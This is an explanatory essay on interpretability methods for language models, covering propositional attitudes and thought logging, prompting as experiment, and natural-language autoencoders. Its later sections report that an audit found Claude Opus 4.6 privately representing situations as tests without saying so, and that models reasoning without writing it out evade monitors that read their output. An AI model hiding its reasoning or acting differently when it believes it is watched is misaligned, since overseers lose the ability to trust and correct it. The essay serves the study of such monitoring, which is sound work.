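The philosopher David Chalmers wants researchers to look for a model's propositional attitudes, which are more familiar than algorithms. A **propositional attitude** is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing that it will rain or wanting it to. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that finding a model's concepts is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to identify the model's attitude, since a model may represent that banks often deny loans to some group either because it has learned this fact or because it has this outcome as a goal.

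Chalmers's long-term aim is **thought logging**, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. He counts a thermostat as having a goal of 70 degrees, in a loose sense, so work on thought logging can proceed before anyone settles whether AI systems have minds.

To find these attitudes, Donald Davidson proposed in the 1970s to infer a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour, and David Lewis allowed any physical fact about the person as evidence. Inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour is difficult because they affect it jointly. Suppose an agent will pay up to £2 for a ticket that wins a prize if it rains tomorrow. The agent may give rain a probability of 0.5 and value the prize at £4, or give rain a probability of 0.25 and value the prize at £8. More behaviour can distinguish the two cases. For a ticket that wins the same prize on the toss of a fair coin, the agent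 should pay up to £2 if it values the prize at £4, and up to £4 if it values the prize at £8.

A log based on such choices could predict the agent's behaviour well, but it would still be a phenomenal model. To go further, researchers would need to find an internal state that represents the probability of rain. Raising it should raise the price of every ticket that depends on rain, but not the price of the coin ticket. Raising a state that represents the value of the prize should raise the price of both tickets. If no states behave like this, the agent acts *as if* it had these attitudes, and its choices may stop matching them in unfamiliar situations.

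Beliefs that are not in use pose a further problem. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers expects a network's standing beliefs of this kind to be in its weights, and its current judgements to be in its activations. Recording activations would therefore miss a standing belief until something brought it into use.

### Prompting as an experiment

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, defend **prompt science**, a method that needs no access to the inside of a model. It varies the wording of prompts to discover and confirm regularities in what a model does, whereas prompt engineering looks for the wording that works best. Holtzman and Tan compare prompt science to the behavioural study of an organism.

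One of their examples is a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, so that a shift of three turns CAT into FDW. Researchers found that a model could decode such messages but had trouble encoding them, although both directions use the same rule. Another example is that adding "let's think step by step" to a question improves answers in mathematics. By Woodward's standard these findings are causal, because changing the words changes the result. But all their variables are inputs or outputs, so they would fail Kaplan and Craver's 3M constraint unless someone added an account of what happens in between.

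The second finding does not explain why writing out the steps helps. The model may use what it has written, or the longer answer may give it more computation. Holtzman and Tan mention later work in which models used the extra computation without writing out any reasoning.

Prompts can sometimes test explanations of this kind too. Keller and Eisenmann describe a task in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, an early model, could predict that the character would expect chocolate. But Ullman showed that it could fail when the bag was transparent, and doubted that such models represent other people's beliefs at all. When Pi and colleagues spelled out what follows from details like the transparent bag, many of the errors disappeared, which suggests that the model's weakness was its knowledge of the world. Stronger evidence would come from finding a state for the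 character's belief, swapping "popcorn" for "chocolate" there, and seeing the prediction change.

Holtzman and Tan say that interpretability has so far mostly confirmed what researchers suspected, while prompting has revealed abilities nobody was looking for. They regard the two as complementary, so they too hold only the weak claim.

### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the largest, has moved partly towards higher-level description. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now puts more effort into work that should improve safety within about 18 months and into describing models at different levels of abstraction.

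Translating internal activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who only read what it writes may miss more. Difficulty and urgency are good reasons to change priorities, but they don't show that a full mechanistic explanation is impossible.

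Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives the activations from one point in the model and writes a description in ordinary language.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations.
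3. Training rewards the pair when the reproduced activations are close to the original ones.

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers checked their case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the user is a nurse" whenever the activations represent the user as a woman, and the reconstructor learns to read it that way. The reconstructor would recover the activations correctly, but a human reader would be misled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training, which makes this less likely in general but doesn't rule it out in any one case. There may also be no accurate word for what the activations represent.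 Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines have different concepts, and that we need new words for the machines' concepts.

Such a description resembles an entry in Chalmers's log because it can state a whole proposition, whereas the Jacobian lens, another of Anthropic's tools, only reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version of the lens that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. But even a perfect description of a state, such as "the model represents this as a test", doesn't explain what produced that state or what it does next.

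The report can become part of a mechanistic explanation if researchers use it to intervene on the model. Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, they could change "this is a test" to "this is a real user", insert the resulting activations into the model, and see whether it behaves differently. This would be a form of activation patching with the prediction written in English, and it would need the same precautions as any other patching.

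### What pluralism rules out

If the study of language models includes circuits, training, beliefs and prompts, it is natural to be a pluralist and accept several kinds of explanation. The 2026 conference paper *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* sorts explanations by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies this scheme to grokking and to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Some familiar explanations differ on three of these dimensions roughly as follows.

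| Explanation | Level | Time | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network adds by placing numbers on circles | Groups of units | After training | Networks that do modular addition |
| Weight decay favours circles over memorising | All the weights together | During training | Networks with enough examples and weight decay |
| Haiku reached "Austin" by way of Texas | Groups of units | One answer | One prompt and its variants |
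| More data lowers the loss | The whole network | Across training runs | Many networks |

The two explanations of modular addition are compatible because one explains how the network works and the other explains how it came to work that way. In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue that researchers neglect the second kind of question by treating models as fixed objects rather than snapshots of a process.

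Pluralism doesn't make every pair of explanations compatible. "This network multiplies cosines" and "this network uses only the midpoint" describe the same step in the same trained network, so it would be a mistake to accept both. Likewise, a model has either lost a piece of knowledge or still holds it somewhere, and a pluralist can't accept both accounts just because they come from different methods.

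A pluralist can also reject explanations that would seem just as good if there were nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain. They found apparent responses to the people's emotions because they had deliberately used a standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

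Higher-level descriptions need the same test. If a verbalizer wrote equally convincing accounts of what a trained and an untrained network were "thinking", those accounts would not be evidence that the trained network had thoughts.
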